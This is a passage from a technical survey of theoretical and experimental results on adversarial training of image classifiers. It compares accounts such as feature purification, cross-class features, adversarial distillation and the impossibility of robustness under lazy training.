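Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They define a feature as an output of the last hidden layer. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images, then compare classes by the cosine similarity of these contributions. They add up the positive similarities over all pairs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, for a total of at most 90.

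For a variant of ResNet-18, the results were:

| Stage of adversarial training | Similarity total | Robust accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best epoch (108) | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch (200) | 9.0 | 42.5% |

During adversarial training, the network first relies more on features shared between classes, then largely stops using them. This decline coincides with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data but falls on new data. Wei and colleagues explain that a shared feature such as a wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as "car", so the network can reduce its training loss further by relying on patterns that belong to one class.

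They prove a version of this for a linear model with three classes. Each class has one pattern of its own and shares one pattern with each of the other two. Above a certain attack radius, adversarial training sets the weight on shared patterns to zero and keeps weight only on each class's own pattern. Any positive weight on the shared patterns, up to the weight of the class's own pattern, would improve robust accuracy. Softened labels let the model keep shared patterns at a larger radius.

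These measurements concern how the output layer uses the hidden features, which may have stayed the same while the output layer reweighted them. The results therefore do not contradict purification in the hidden weights, but they show that a comparison between clean and adversarial training can depend on when the adversarial phase stops.

Late in training, the hidden weights can also acquire new fragile components. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) analyse a method in which a student network trains on adversarial examples to match the softened predictions of a robust teacher. They ask why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

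Their model has two robust patterns, and the student can represent only one of them. Most training examples contain the pattern that the student can learn, and a few contain the other. The remaining patches of every example are random noise. Lee and Chung prove that the student learns its robust pattern in every case, but that the result then depends on the teacher:

- A teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable examples keeps the student from memorising their noise over a long stretch of training, and the student's robust error approaches zero.
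- A teacher that is confident about them pushes the student to fit their labels by memorising noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise, and the student's robust error is at least about 50%.

Ordinary adversarial training has the same effect as the confident teacher, because its labels always assign all the probability to one class. If there are no unlearnable examples, the weights do not encode the noise.

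Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and random starts, and all 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their best epoch and their last when the teacher was confident on the hard images, and 0.5 points when it was uncertain.

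Unlike the dense mixture, the memorised noise comes from individual examples and is introduced by adversarial training. A network could therefore lose its dense mixtures early in adversarial training and memorise noise later.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The theories and toy models make different assumptions, which explain many of their differences:

| Account | Starting weights | Data | Attack in training | Change in the network |
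|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | Clean-trained | Many perpendicular patterns, each slightly stronger than the attack | One gradient step for the full guarantee | Features stay, minus a faint mixture |
| Patch model | Random | A few patterns stronger than the attack and many that it can cancel | One gradient step against the correct class | Strong patterns outgrow weak ones |
| Superposition | Random | 100 inputs squeezed into 20 dimensions, no labels | One gradient step, on half of the loss | Fewer stored features, less overlap |
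| Distillation | Random | One strong pattern per input, which the student cannot always represent | Changes only the patch with the pattern | Strong pattern learned, noise sometimes memorised |

The theorems about purification and the patch model are compatible because they describe different data. In the sparse coding model, every pattern is strong enough to survive the attack, so the network can keep them all and remove only the mixture. In the patch model, each weak pattern is fragile, so a network that relies on weak patterns has to learn other patterns. Both kinds of fragility could easily occur in photographs.

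Allen-Zhu and Li present purification as a principle that also holds for real networks. The patch model conflicts with that general claim because its network learns new, robust patterns. The different starting points do not remove this conflict. If adversarial training on the patch data began from a clean-trained network, the attack would immediately cancel the weak patterns and the loss would rise. The growth equations suggest that the strong patterns would then grow from almost nothing, which would be replacement in any ordinary sense, although Li and Li do not prove this case.

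The weight similarities from the purification experiments might not reveal such a replacement. With 100 filters per class, the filter whose random start best suits the strong pattern is usually not the one that learned the weak pattern. The strong pattern could therefore grow in a filter that clean training had left almost idle, while the filter with the weak pattern kept its direction. Most filters would look unchanged even though the network had switched patterns. This is less likely in Allen-Zhu and Li's own networks, where clean training had turned most filters far from their random start and left few idle.

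A better test would identify the patterns themselves. Bereska and colleagues propose training one sparse autoencoder jointly on a clean-trained network and an adversarially trained one, so that both share a single list of candidate features. This would work even if the two networks arranged their neurons differently. The accounts predict different lists:

- If adversarial training purifies, both networks should use nearly the same candidates.
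- If it replaces, some candidates should be active mainly in the clean-trained network and others mainly in the adversarially trained one.
- If it reduces superposition by dropping features, the adversarially trained network should use a subset of the other's candidates.
- If it rearranges features, both should use the same candidates, but with different angles between their directions.

The joint training for this test would have to include attacked images, on which the mixture becomes large enough to detect. In the worked example with 400 active patterns, the mixture supplies less than 1% of an active neuron's response to a clean image, so an autoencoder trained only on clean images would probably treat it as noise.

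## Can a network that keeps its initial features be robust?

Purification, replacement and superposition all explain robustness as a change in what the hidden layer represents. But a network might become robust just by reweighting the features it started with. Lazy training allows only this reweighting, because it leaves the features fixed.

Two theorems rule out robustness for networks that keep their initial features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for every possible weighting of the fixed features on one kind of data. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove it for any data on the unit sphere, but only for networks whose weights stay very close to their random initial values.

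### Why a frozen neuron cannot ignore weak patterns

In the sparse coding model, a robust network has to ignore small added amounts of patterns that the original input lacks. A trained neuron can do this because its threshold applies mainly to one pattern. A frozen neuron has a random weight vector with components of similar size along all d patterns, so its threshold applies to a weighted sum of them all. It therefore cannot block one weak pattern and let a strong one through. Allen-Zhu and Li give this as the main intuition for why simple models fail on their data.

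Polynomials have the same weakness, and the proof treats a frozen network as approximately a polynomial. Suppose that each coordinate of the input is one pattern, and that a classifier adds up the coordinates after raising each to an odd power r, with weights of +1 or −1. A power shrinks small amounts more than large ones, so it works as a soft threshold. For illustration, take a billion patterns, 100 of them active with magnitude 0.1, and an attack that can change each coordinate by 0.001:

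| Rule applied to each coordinate | Typical output on a clean input | Largest change through absent patterns |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| x³ | 0.01 | 1 |
| x⁵ | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| x if its magnitude is at least 0.05, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cube reduces the attacker's advantage from a factor of a million to a factor of 100, and the fifth power removes it. But the absent patterns together contribute about dεʳ, where d is the number of patterns, ε is the attack radius and r is the power. For any fixed power and radius, the attack therefore succeeds again once there are enough patterns.

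High powers also spoil the predictions on clean inputs. A few active patterns have size 1 instead of 0.1, and raised to the fifth power, one of these counts as much as 100,000 typical ones. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a cubic rule is not a good way to suppress noise, because active patterns vary so much in size that the polynomial has to be nearly linear over the larger values. They also argue that when the Gaussian noise is as large as the signal, no polynomial of constant degree is accurate even on clean inputs.

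### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 5.6 concerns functions of the form

p(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) (vᵢ·x).

The switch sᵢ(x) is 1 if neuron i is active at x and 0 otherwise, with a little noise to smooth the jump. Each switch's random weight vector and threshold stay fixed, and training changes only the vectors vᵢ. Apart from the network's initial output, this is the linear model that lazy training follows. It has as many trainable parameters as the real network's hidden layer, with no limit on their size.

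The data are the simplest case of the sparse coding model, in which each coordinate is one pattern and there is no noise. The linear rule w*·x then classifies every clean input correctly. The theorem shows that, for any width polynomial in d, with high probability over the frozen weights, every choice of the vectors vᵢ gives a robust error of at least (1 − o(1))/2 under an ℓ∞ attack. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a robust error of 1/2, so no function in the class does meaningfully better than one that ignores its input. Because the bound holds for all vᵢ at once, it applies however they are chosen, including by clean or adversarial training.

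The paper's main text sets the number of active patterns k to 1/dᶜ and the radius to 1/k¹⁰⁰. The value for k must be a misprint, because it is below one. The full version, Theorem G.1 in the appendix, has a radius of 1/dᶜ for a small constant c and allows any k between d^(c/100) and d^(0.5 − c/100). At the lower end of this range, 1/dᶜ equals 1/k¹⁰⁰, so k in the main text is evidently meant to be a small positive power of d.

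The comparison with a trained network also depends on k being near that lower end. Theorem 5.4 shows that adversarial training makes the real network robust up to a radius of about 1/k^1.75, which is far larger than 1/k¹⁰⁰. But the radius in Theorem G.1 stays at 1/dᶜ as k grows. Once k exceeds about d^(0.57c), that radius is larger than the one the trained network provably withstands. Once k exceeds d^(2c), the attacker can erase a typical active pattern, so the failure of frozen features is no longer surprising.

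The proof requires the constant c to be below 1/200,000, so the data would need about 2^20,000,000 dimensions to have even two active patterns at the lower end. The theorem describes a limit and gives no usable radius for real images.

The definition of the class contains another slip. Allen-Zhu and Li's symmetric neurons each have two switches, one for a strong positive match and one for a strong negative match. The network's gradient contains their sum, the sᵢ above, but the printed definition has their difference. With the difference, p(x) would equal p(−x) for every input. Since x and −x are equally likely and have opposite labels, every function in the class would then be wrong on half of the clean inputs, and the theorem would be trivial. The appendix works out the expansion only for the difference, but the central step of the proof works for any polynomial of constant degree, so the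 result should carry over to the sum.

### How one perturbation outweighs many inputs

The linear case, p(x) = L·x for some vector L, shows the main idea of the proof. As in logistic regression, the strongest ℓ∞ perturbation changes the output by ε‖L‖₁.

There are sets of √d inputs in which no two share an active pattern, because each input contains only about k of the d patterns and k is smaller than √d. Each coordinate of L affects the output for at most one input in such a set, and no entry of an input is larger than 1. The magnitudes of the outputs therefore add up to at most ‖L‖₁ and average at most ‖L‖₁/√d.

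If ε is much larger than 1/√d, the perturbation outweighs almost every input in the set. Adding it to both z and −z then gives outputs with the same sign. But z and −z have opposite labels, so the classifier gets one of them wrong. Since both are equally likely, the robust error is at least about one half.

For a network with frozen neurons, Allen-Zhu and Li reach the same conclusion in four steps:

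1. They give up half of the attack radius and use it for random noise in every coordinate. If the network classifies an input correctly under every allowed perturbation, its average output under the noise must have the right sign too, up to a negligible error. The average is a smooth function, even though the original switches jump.
2. They write each smoothed switch as a power series in wᵢ·x / (ε‖wᵢ‖). The length of wᵢ is about √d, so this ratio is very small, and the terms above some constant degree are negligible. What remains is a polynomial of constant degree.
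3. They show that the terms of this polynomial cannot all cancel. The frozen weight vectors point in nearly perpendicular directions, so for any choice of the vᵢ, some term stays much larger than everything that step 2 neglected.
4. They choose the perturbation to which the polynomial's terms respond most strongly, and compare it with √d inputs that share no active patterns. Suppose many of these inputs could change the output by a similar amount. The attacker could then shrink them by a factor of ε and combine them, with suitable signs, into a single allowed perturbation with an even stronger response. That contradicts the choice of the strongest one.

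Shrinking the inputs can scale a degree-R term down to εᴿ times its size, so the argument works only if εᴿ is well above 1/√d. R grows with the exponent of the network's width, which is why c has to be so small.

Corollary 5.7 extends the result to every polynomial of constant degree. Allen-Zhu and Li derive it from earlier work showing that a large enough frozen network can represent such polynomials, but it also follows directly from step 4. The degree has to be fixed before the radius, because a higher degree requires a smaller c.

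In complexity theory, the threshold degree of a classification problem is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign always matches the label. For these data it is one, since a linear rule works, but it is larger than any constant if the sign must also match under attack. Allen-Zhu and Li present this as the first problem with such a gap that a ReLU network can learn robustly by gradient descent.

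They also connect the theorem with an observation by Goodfellow, Mądry and their colleagues that robust networks need more capacity than accurate ones. The trained network has more capacity in this sense because it can align its thresholds with individual patterns, which the frozen model cannot do, even though both have the same number of adjustable weights.

### Networks within a short distance of their random start

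Wang and colleagues study real networks instead of their linear approximations. The network has m hidden neurons and no thresholds:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ·x).

Each aₛ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The entries of each wₛ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the inputs have length 1. The lazy regime is the set of networks in which no wₛ has moved further than C/√m from its start, for some constant C. In several proofs that gradient descent can fit its training data and generalise, the weights stay within this distance.

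Each weight vector starts with a length of about √d, so the movement is small relative to that length. With 784 inputs, 100,000 neurons and C = 10, a vector of length 28 can move by about 0.03.

By Theorem 3.1, for a fixed input x, with probability at least 1 − γ over the random initialization, a single gradient step of length order 1/√d flips the prediction at x for every network in the lazy regime. The theorem requires the width m to be between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24), and at least a constant times log(1/γ).

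The proof builds on *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), which showed the same for untrained networks. Bubeck and colleagues took their result as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. A random network is almost exactly linear at the scale that matters for the attack, and Wang and colleagues show that this remains true after lazy training.

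### Three bounds

At the random start, each wₛ·x is Gaussian with variance 1, and the random signs aₛ make the m terms mostly cancel. Their sum is about √m in size, so the factor 1/√m gives an output of order 1. When a weight vector moves by C/√m, its neuron's output changes by at most C/√m, because x has length 1. Over all m neurons, after the same scaling, the total change is at most C. This bound determines the size of the regime, because C/√m is the largest movement for which it keeps the output at order 1.

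The gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d. It equals 1/√m times the sum of aₛwₛ over the active neurons. About half the neurons are active, and each contributes a random vector of length about √d, so the gradient's initial length is about √(d/2). Training can change these vectors, which adds at most C to the length. It can also switch neurons on or off, but only those that started with wₛ·x within C/√m of zero. With high probability, there are about √m of these, too few to change the length much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's length is at least √d/4 everywhere in the lazy regime.

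The gradient is also nearly constant close to x, changing by at most a small fraction of √d. A perturbation of length 1/√d typically changes wₛ·x by about 1/√d, so few neurons switch. This bound is the hardest of the three to prove because it must hold for every perturbation of that length, including those an attacker has fitted to the weights. Wang and colleagues first bound the change on a fine grid of perturbations and then show that the gradient changes little between grid points. Both limits on the width come from this step.

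To combine the bounds, suppose that f(x) is positive and the attacker takes a step of length t against the gradient. Let D be the largest change in the gradient within that distance. Then

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − t(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − D).

The output f(x) is at most a constant and the bracket is of order √d, so a step of a constant times 1/√d is enough to make the output negative.

For an untrained network with d = 784, the output has a typical size of 0.7 and the gradient has a length of about 20. A step of 0.7/20, or less than 4% of the input's length, flips the prediction.

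Clean training builds the dense mixture from the data, whereas a lazy network's fragility comes from a gradient it inherits almost entirely from its random initialization. To become robust, the network would have to cancel that gradient or produce a much larger output, and its weights move too little during training to do either. Bubeck and colleagues note that, for ReLU networks, the attacker could replace the gradient with the sum of all aₛwₛ. Like the attack along Mw*, this uses the same direction for every input, but the direction depends on the random weights. Two independently initialized networks have almost perpendicular directions, so an attack along one network's direction should not transfer to the other.

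### From one input to a whole data set

Corollary 3.2 extends the theorem from a single input to any distribution on the unit sphere. With probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the lazy regime has robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

For any given input, the theorem's conclusion fails with probability at most γ. So on average over random initializations, at most a fraction γ of the inputs can be safe for any network in the regime. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this fraction exceeds 10% is at most 10γ. The argument doesn't depend on the labels, because if f has opposite signs at x and x + δ, the network misclassifies one of the two points whichever label is correct.

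On balanced data, a constant classifier has an error of one half, which is better than 0.9. The class of networks with frozen features contains constant classifiers, so the lower bound on its error cannot exceed one half. The bound for the lazy regime can be higher because every network in that regime keeps the large gradient of its random initialization and therefore cannot be constant.

Like Theorem 5.6, the result holds for all permitted weights at once. The network would be fragile even if an algorithm chose the weights with full knowledge of the test data and the attack. The result therefore also covers adversarial training, as long as the weights stay within the permitted distance. Wang and colleagues point out that this may undermine an earlier convergence proof by Gao and colleagues, which assumes that a robust network exists close to the random initialization.

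Rescaling the network does not help either. Multiplying all hidden weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the theorem also covers all positive multiples of lazy networks, including some whose weights are very far from their initial values. A network can fall outside the theorem only if its weight vectors change relative to each other or to their original directions.

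### Experiments on two digits

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They shrank the images to vary the number of pixels, d, from 25 to 784.

The clean-training experiments used networks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons and stopped training as soon as any weight vector had moved further than C/√m from its initial value, with C between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. The shortest gradient step that flipped a prediction, relative to the length of the image, shrank roughly as 1/√d, and the gradient grew roughly as √d. Both results agree with the theorem. Networks whose weights could move further from their initial values took larger perturbations to fool.

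The more informative experiments used adversarial training with PGD. If an update moved a weight vector outside the permitted region, Wang and colleagues moved it back to the region's edge. They then measured accuracy under PGD attacks on images scaled to length 1.

With 1,000 neurons and a permitted distance from initialization of 10/√1000, or 0.32, the networks withstood perturbations with a radius below about 5/√d, but their robust accuracy fell to zero at slightly larger ones. For full-size images, the limit was about 0.18. So adversarial training could not make a network robust to larger perturbations if it had to stay close to its random start, even on a task this easy.

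Next, they fixed d at 784 and the radius at 0.2 and varied the permitted distance. Below about 25/√m, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. Slightly above it, adversarial training produced networks that were completely robust to the PGD attack. This pattern held across the range of widths, so robustness depended on the distance multiplied by √m, as the theorem suggests. Most of these networks were narrower than the theorem requires, since d^2.4 is about nine million when d is 784.

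Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. However, the recovered networks still meet the definition of that regime with C = 25, because 25/√m is a constant divided by √m. The theorem allows this because the attack length it guarantees can grow with C. The experiment therefore shows that letting the weights move slightly farther from initialization gives robustness against one fixed radius, but it does not locate a sharp boundary between lazy training and feature learning.

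It is also unclear how far the features had changed. With 1,000 neurons, the limit of 25/√m on each weight vector's movement is 0.79, while the vector starts with a length of about 28. Its cosine similarity with its starting direction therefore stays at or above about 0.9996. Allen-Zhu and Li applied the same measure to image networks and found that most neurons had a similarity of at most 0.2 to their random start. By that measure, these features would seem not to have moved.

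But the inputs have length 1, so wₛ·x is typically only about 1 at the start. A movement of 0.79 in the right direction can change that response substantially, and it could switch more than half of the neurons on or off at a given input. In high dimensions, a neuron can respond quite differently to real images while its weight vector barely turns. The recovered networks may therefore have changed what their neurons detect, but the accuracy figures do not show whether they did.

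### Too little movement, or the wrong features

A very easy data set shows that lazy networks and frozen features fail for different reasons. Suppose that one class consists of a single unit vector u and the other of −u. The rule u·x withstands any perturbation shorter than 1. Frozen features are good enough for these data. A model with frozen neurons can come close to the rule if its vectors vᵢ are large enough, because each vᵢ only needs a component along u.

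Wang and colleagues' theorem still applies here, so every network in their lazy regime is fragile. The weights cannot move far enough for the useful part of the output to outweigh the random gradient. More movement would solve the problem, and the network might not need new features.

Larger coefficients do not help on the sparse data of Theorem 5.6, because they amplify the attacker's perturbation along with the input. The network has to change the hidden weights that control its switches. Theorem 5.6 is therefore the better evidence that robustness can require feature learning, although it covers only one family of data. For smooth regression problems, by contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that fixed features can be as robust as any method when training stops early.

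Both theorems are stronger than a proof that one training procedure produces a non-robust network. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves a result of that narrower kind, for the classifier produced by jointly training both layers in the NTK regime on one synthetic data set. Changing only the first coordinate of an input is enough to flip this classifier's prediction, whatever the other coordinates contain. This leaves open the possibility that a different weighting of the same features would have been robust, which Theorem 5.6 rules out for its own data.

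Neither theorem implies that a network becomes robust once its features change. The clean-trained network of Theorem 5.1 is a counterexample. Its weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to their random initial values, so it has learned features, but the dense mixture still makes it fragile.

By the earlier estimate, the mixture allows an ℓ∞ attack to succeed at a radius of about 1/k². A clean-trained network should therefore still be safe at a radius of 1/k¹⁰⁰, where Theorem 5.6 shows that frozen features fail. The theorem separates learned features from frozen ones, but not adversarial training from clean training, which differ in robustness only at much larger perturbations.

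The cluster data of Li and colleagues give a second counterexample, because clean training makes each neuron learn a fragile average of the cluster centres in one class. Li and colleagues prove that changing the neurons' thresholds cannot repair such a network. Any thresholds that keep clean accuracy close to 100% leave the averaged network with zero robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k).

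## How general are the results against lazy training?

Wang and colleagues proved that networks whose weights are close to their random initialization are vulnerable to adversarial attack, for any data on the unit sphere. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, had already proved that adversarial training succeeds near random initialization. Both results can be correct because they assume different limits on how far the weights move and different initial functions.

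### A convergence proof that seems to disagree

Gao and colleagues' argument has two parts. The first shows that, when a wide enough network is trained adversarially, its training loss under the attack used in training comes close at some step to the lowest worst-case loss of any network within a given distance of the initial weights.

In the second part, Gao and colleagues have to show that the region contains a robust network. To do this, they assume that some function in the NTK's function space comes as close as desired to the correct label at every training input and under every allowed perturbation.

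Wang and colleagues reply that their own theorem may contradict this assumption. Without it, the convergence result guarantees only that training approaches the best available loss, which could be high. They add that the earlier proof bounds robust error only on the training data.

The last point cannot explain the disagreement, because Corollary 3.2 of Wang and colleagues holds for any distribution on the sphere, including the uniform distribution over the training inputs. Under the corollary's conditions, lazy networks are therefore almost always fragile on at least 90% of the training set.

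The assumption is also safer than the reply suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that it holds for many activation functions because their kernels are universal, meaning functions in the kernel's space can approximate any continuous function. If the perturbation regions of differently labelled inputs do not touch, some continuous function labels them all correctly, and functions in a universal kernel's space can approximate it.

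The results differ mainly in how far the weights may move from their initial values. Wang and colleagues let each of the m weight vectors move by at most C/√m, where C is a constant that does not depend on the number of inputs d. Gao and colleagues fix the data first, then let the weights move by a total distance R (the square root of the summed squared changes), which can be as large as the data require.

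If every weight vector moves by C/√m, the total distance is C, so the two regions are comparable when R equals C. But R may grow with d, and the general bounds of Gao and colleagues are exponential in d. The width required for their convergence result grows as R⁴, so it can also exceed the largest width that the impossibility theorem covers. The convergence result is therefore a weak guarantee for practical networks, but it does not contradict the theorem.

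### Cancelling the random starting function

The two-layer network of Gao and colleagues is also initialized differently. Its neurons come in pairs with the same random weight vector and opposite output weights, so each pair cancels and the untrained network outputs zero everywhere. The two weight vectors can become different during training. Gao and colleagues use the pairing to avoid a technical nuisance, and Wang and colleagues list it among the "potentially unimportant" differences between the two settings.

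The impossibility proof, however, does not work with paired weights. It gets a lower bound on the length of the input gradient by taking the length at the start, about √(d/2), and subtracting the most that lazy training can change it. With pairing, the gradient starts at zero, so the bound is negative and any gradient satisfies it.

Wang and colleagues do not work out this case, but their estimates of the changes now give an upper limit on the gradient. Weight movement contributes at most C, and neurons that switch on or off contribute little more in networks as wide as the theorem requires. The length of the gradient at a given input is therefore at most of order C, however large d is.

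A simple construction shows that the theorem itself fails for paired weights. Take the earlier data set with one class at a unit vector u and the other at −u. In every pair, move the neuron with the positive output weight by (C/√m)u and the other by −(C/√m)u. At an input x, a pair with starting weights w then contributes

(1/√m) [ReLU(w·x + t) − ReLU(w·x − t)], with t = (C/√m)(u·x).

Because ReLU never decreases, this contribution is either zero or has the sign of u·x. With many more neurons than inputs, at least one pair is active at every x, so the network always predicts the sign of u·x. It is therefore as robust as the rule u·x, although no weight vector has moved more than C/√m.

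With independent weights, the same movement would add the same useful output to a random function. For d = 784 and C = 10, the useful output is about 5 at the input u, but the random function's gradient still has length about 20, so a perturbation of length about 0.25 would flip the prediction. The paired network's features are just as fixed, so the fragility here comes from the random starting function, not from the lack of feature learning.

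Real images are a harder case than two opposite points. Repeating Wang and colleagues' two-digit experiments with paired weights would show how much of the measured fragility disappears.

### A small random start can be enough

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves a convergence result for independent ReLU neurons. Its initialization makes the starting function small instead of cancelling it. In a network of width m, the hidden weights start with variance 1/m, and the output weights are ±1/m^(1/3). With high probability, the starting output at a given input is at most of order 1/m^(1/6), which vanishes as m grows. Each hidden weight vector may move by R/m^(2/3), which is enough to change the output by order R.

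Rescaling the weights makes this comparable with the impossibility theorem and leaves every prediction unchanged. On Wang and colleagues' scale, each weight vector may move by R/m^(1/6), which is m^(1/3) times as far as R/√m, or 100 times as far in a network with a million neurons.

Such a network lies outside the region that the theorem covers, but it is still lazy in the usual sense. The share of neurons that switch at a given input is at most of order R/m^(1/6), and a linear model over the initial features approximates the network closely. A network can therefore leave that region without learning new features.

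Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this setting brings the training loss under attack below any chosen level. Their main condition is that the training inputs are well separated. Any two of them, even with the same label, must be at least a distance Δ apart, where Δ is more than twice the attack's ℓ₂ radius ρ. The required width is polynomial in d and in

(n/τ)^(1/κ), with κ = Δ(Δ − 2ρ),

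where n is the number of training examples and τ is the target loss.

The exponent 1/κ makes the result very sensitive to close pairs. Random inputs in this setting are about 1.22 apart, so an attack radius of 0.05 gives an exponent of about 0.7. If the closest pair is 0.2 apart, the exponent is 50. For 50,000 images and a target loss of 0.1, the expression above is then about 10²⁸⁵. Zhang and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour distances for 500 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that very few images are too close to another image. They suggest leaving those out and counting them as errors.

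Their proof builds a robust function from one bump for each training input:

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x).

All inputs have length 1, so the inner product xᵢ·x measures how close x is to xᵢ. The polynomial q(xᵢ·x) is close to 1 when x is within a distance ρ of xᵢ and close to 0 when x is farther than Δ − ρ away. A wide enough network with nearly fixed features can approximate this sum.

But f* only memorises the training set. A new random input is typically a distance of about 1.22 from every training input, so all the bumps are close to zero there and f* makes no useful prediction. Adversarial training might find a network that generalises better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

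Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem about frozen features is consistent with this result, because it concerns errors on the whole distribution and a very different attack, which can change each of the d coordinates by 1/dᶜ for a tiny constant c. The perturbation can then have an ℓ₂ length of d^(0.5 − c), while the inputs have a length of only about 1, so no two inputs are far enough apart for the separation condition to hold against it.

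### How wide the network has to be

The impossibility theorem of Wang and colleagues covers networks with at least d^2.4 neurons and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). They do not give the constant, so the following table sets it to 1 to give a rough idea of the range of widths the theorem covers. Wang and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves.

| Input | Numbers per input, d | Lower limit on width | Upper limit on width |
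|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 8.8 million | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 230 million | 960 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 2.7 trillion | 39 million |
| Hypothetical larger input | 3,000,000 | 3.5 quadrillion | 3.7 quadrillion |

On this assumption, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about three million, and the network then needs quadrillions of neurons. For any width to satisfy both limits on MNIST, the constant would have to be at least 63,000, so the theorem is best understood as a statement about very large d.

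The lower limit has no unknown constant in front of d^2.4, so it can be compared directly with the experiments. In the clean-training experiments, Wang and colleagues used seven image sizes and three widths. Only four of the 21 combinations have at least d^2.4 neurons: images of 25 pixels with 10,000 neurons, and images of 25, 49 or 100 pixels with 100,000 neurons.

The attack length still fell roughly as 1/√d across the tested sizes. The effect therefore holds well beyond the range the proof covers, and the width limits are probably a by-product of the proof. But all these networks had independent random weights, so the experiments do not separate the effects of fixed features and random initialization.

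A network can also be too small to be robust, whether or not it learns features. Gao and colleagues prove that robustly fitting every possible labelling of n separated inputs requires a VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, of at least order nd, while order n log n is enough for ordinary fitting. In the digit experiments, however, networks with only 1,000 neurons became robust to PGD once their weights could move slightly further, so capacity was not the obstacle there.

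### The choice of fixed features matters

In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) show that two models with fixed features can differ greatly in robustness. They study clean training with squared loss and measure the sensitivity ‖z‖₂ ‖∇f(z)‖₂ at a new input z. This sensitivity should stay bounded as the problem grows.

The first model uses random features, meaning that its hidden layer keeps its random weights and training sets only the output weights. Bombari and colleagues prove that its sensitivity grows at least as fast as N^(1/6), where N is the number of training examples, and that adding neurons does not help. The proof requires noisy labels, more neurons than either training examples or inputs, and N somewhat below d^1.5, where d is the number of inputs. It also requires a smooth activation whose average slope is not zero, such as tanh.

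The second model is the NTK model of a two-layer network with paired starting weights. If the activation is even, such as x², the sensitivity is at most of order √(N/k), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of pairs, so the model becomes robust when k is sufficiently larger than N. In simulations with 400 to 1,600 examples, the sensitivity with x² kept falling as the network grew, while with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher.

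Neither theorem determines what adversarial training could achieve with fixed features. The result against random features concerns only the solution that clean training selects, and its lower bound is proportional to the label noise. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, this result does not rule out a robust weighting of the same features.

The positive result is also narrow. The model is provably robust only when the number of training examples is at most about d, the number of values in each input. The two-digit task far exceeds this limit, with 12,665 training images of 784 pixels each. A small input gradient is also not enough for robust accuracy. With an even activation, the NTK model gives the same output at x and −x, so it would be wrong half the time on the sparse coding data even without an attack.

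Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare fixed and learned features on the same task, which is to learn a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs from unlimited data. They measure the average squared length of the network's input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target function.

With at least as many neurons as inputs, a network that learns its features reaches a value of 1. An NTK model without a random starting function also reaches 1. Both models learn the target exactly, so feature learning brings no extra robustness here. Smaller networks can have smaller gradients than the target, but then their test error is larger.

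Dohmatob and Bietti claim in Theorem 6.2 that restoring the random starting function leaves the NTK model's test error unchanged but raises its squared gradient by the amount the starting function contributes. As printed, these two claims conflict. If the network has at least as many neurons as inputs, the test error is zero, so the trained function equals the target and must have the same gradient. The starting function is quadratic, and the model can represent its negative, so training on unlimited data would cancel it. The reported simulations match both formulas, which suggests that the test error and gradient were not measured on the same trained function.

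In this setting, a random start can do lasting harm only if something prevents training from cancelling it. The limit on movement prevents this in the theorem of Wang and colleagues, and a shortage of data could too. Bombari and colleagues cite that paper and the one by Zhang and colleagues as showing that robustness after lazy training requires a starting output of zero. This claim is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues need only a small starting output to obtain low training loss under attack.

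The scale of the initial weights also matters in deeper lazy networks. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) derive an upper bound on how much a random perturbation changes the output. Two common choices for the initial variance of the hidden weights are 1/m and 2/m. With 1/m, each extra layer divides a factor in the bound by √2. With 2/m, that factor is absent, and depth can increase the bound.

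This fits the idea that a smaller starting function does less harm. But a random perturbation is much weaker than an attack, because with 784 inputs only about 1/28 of its length typically lies along the gradient. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to lazy networks with several hidden layers.

### Which version of the claim stands

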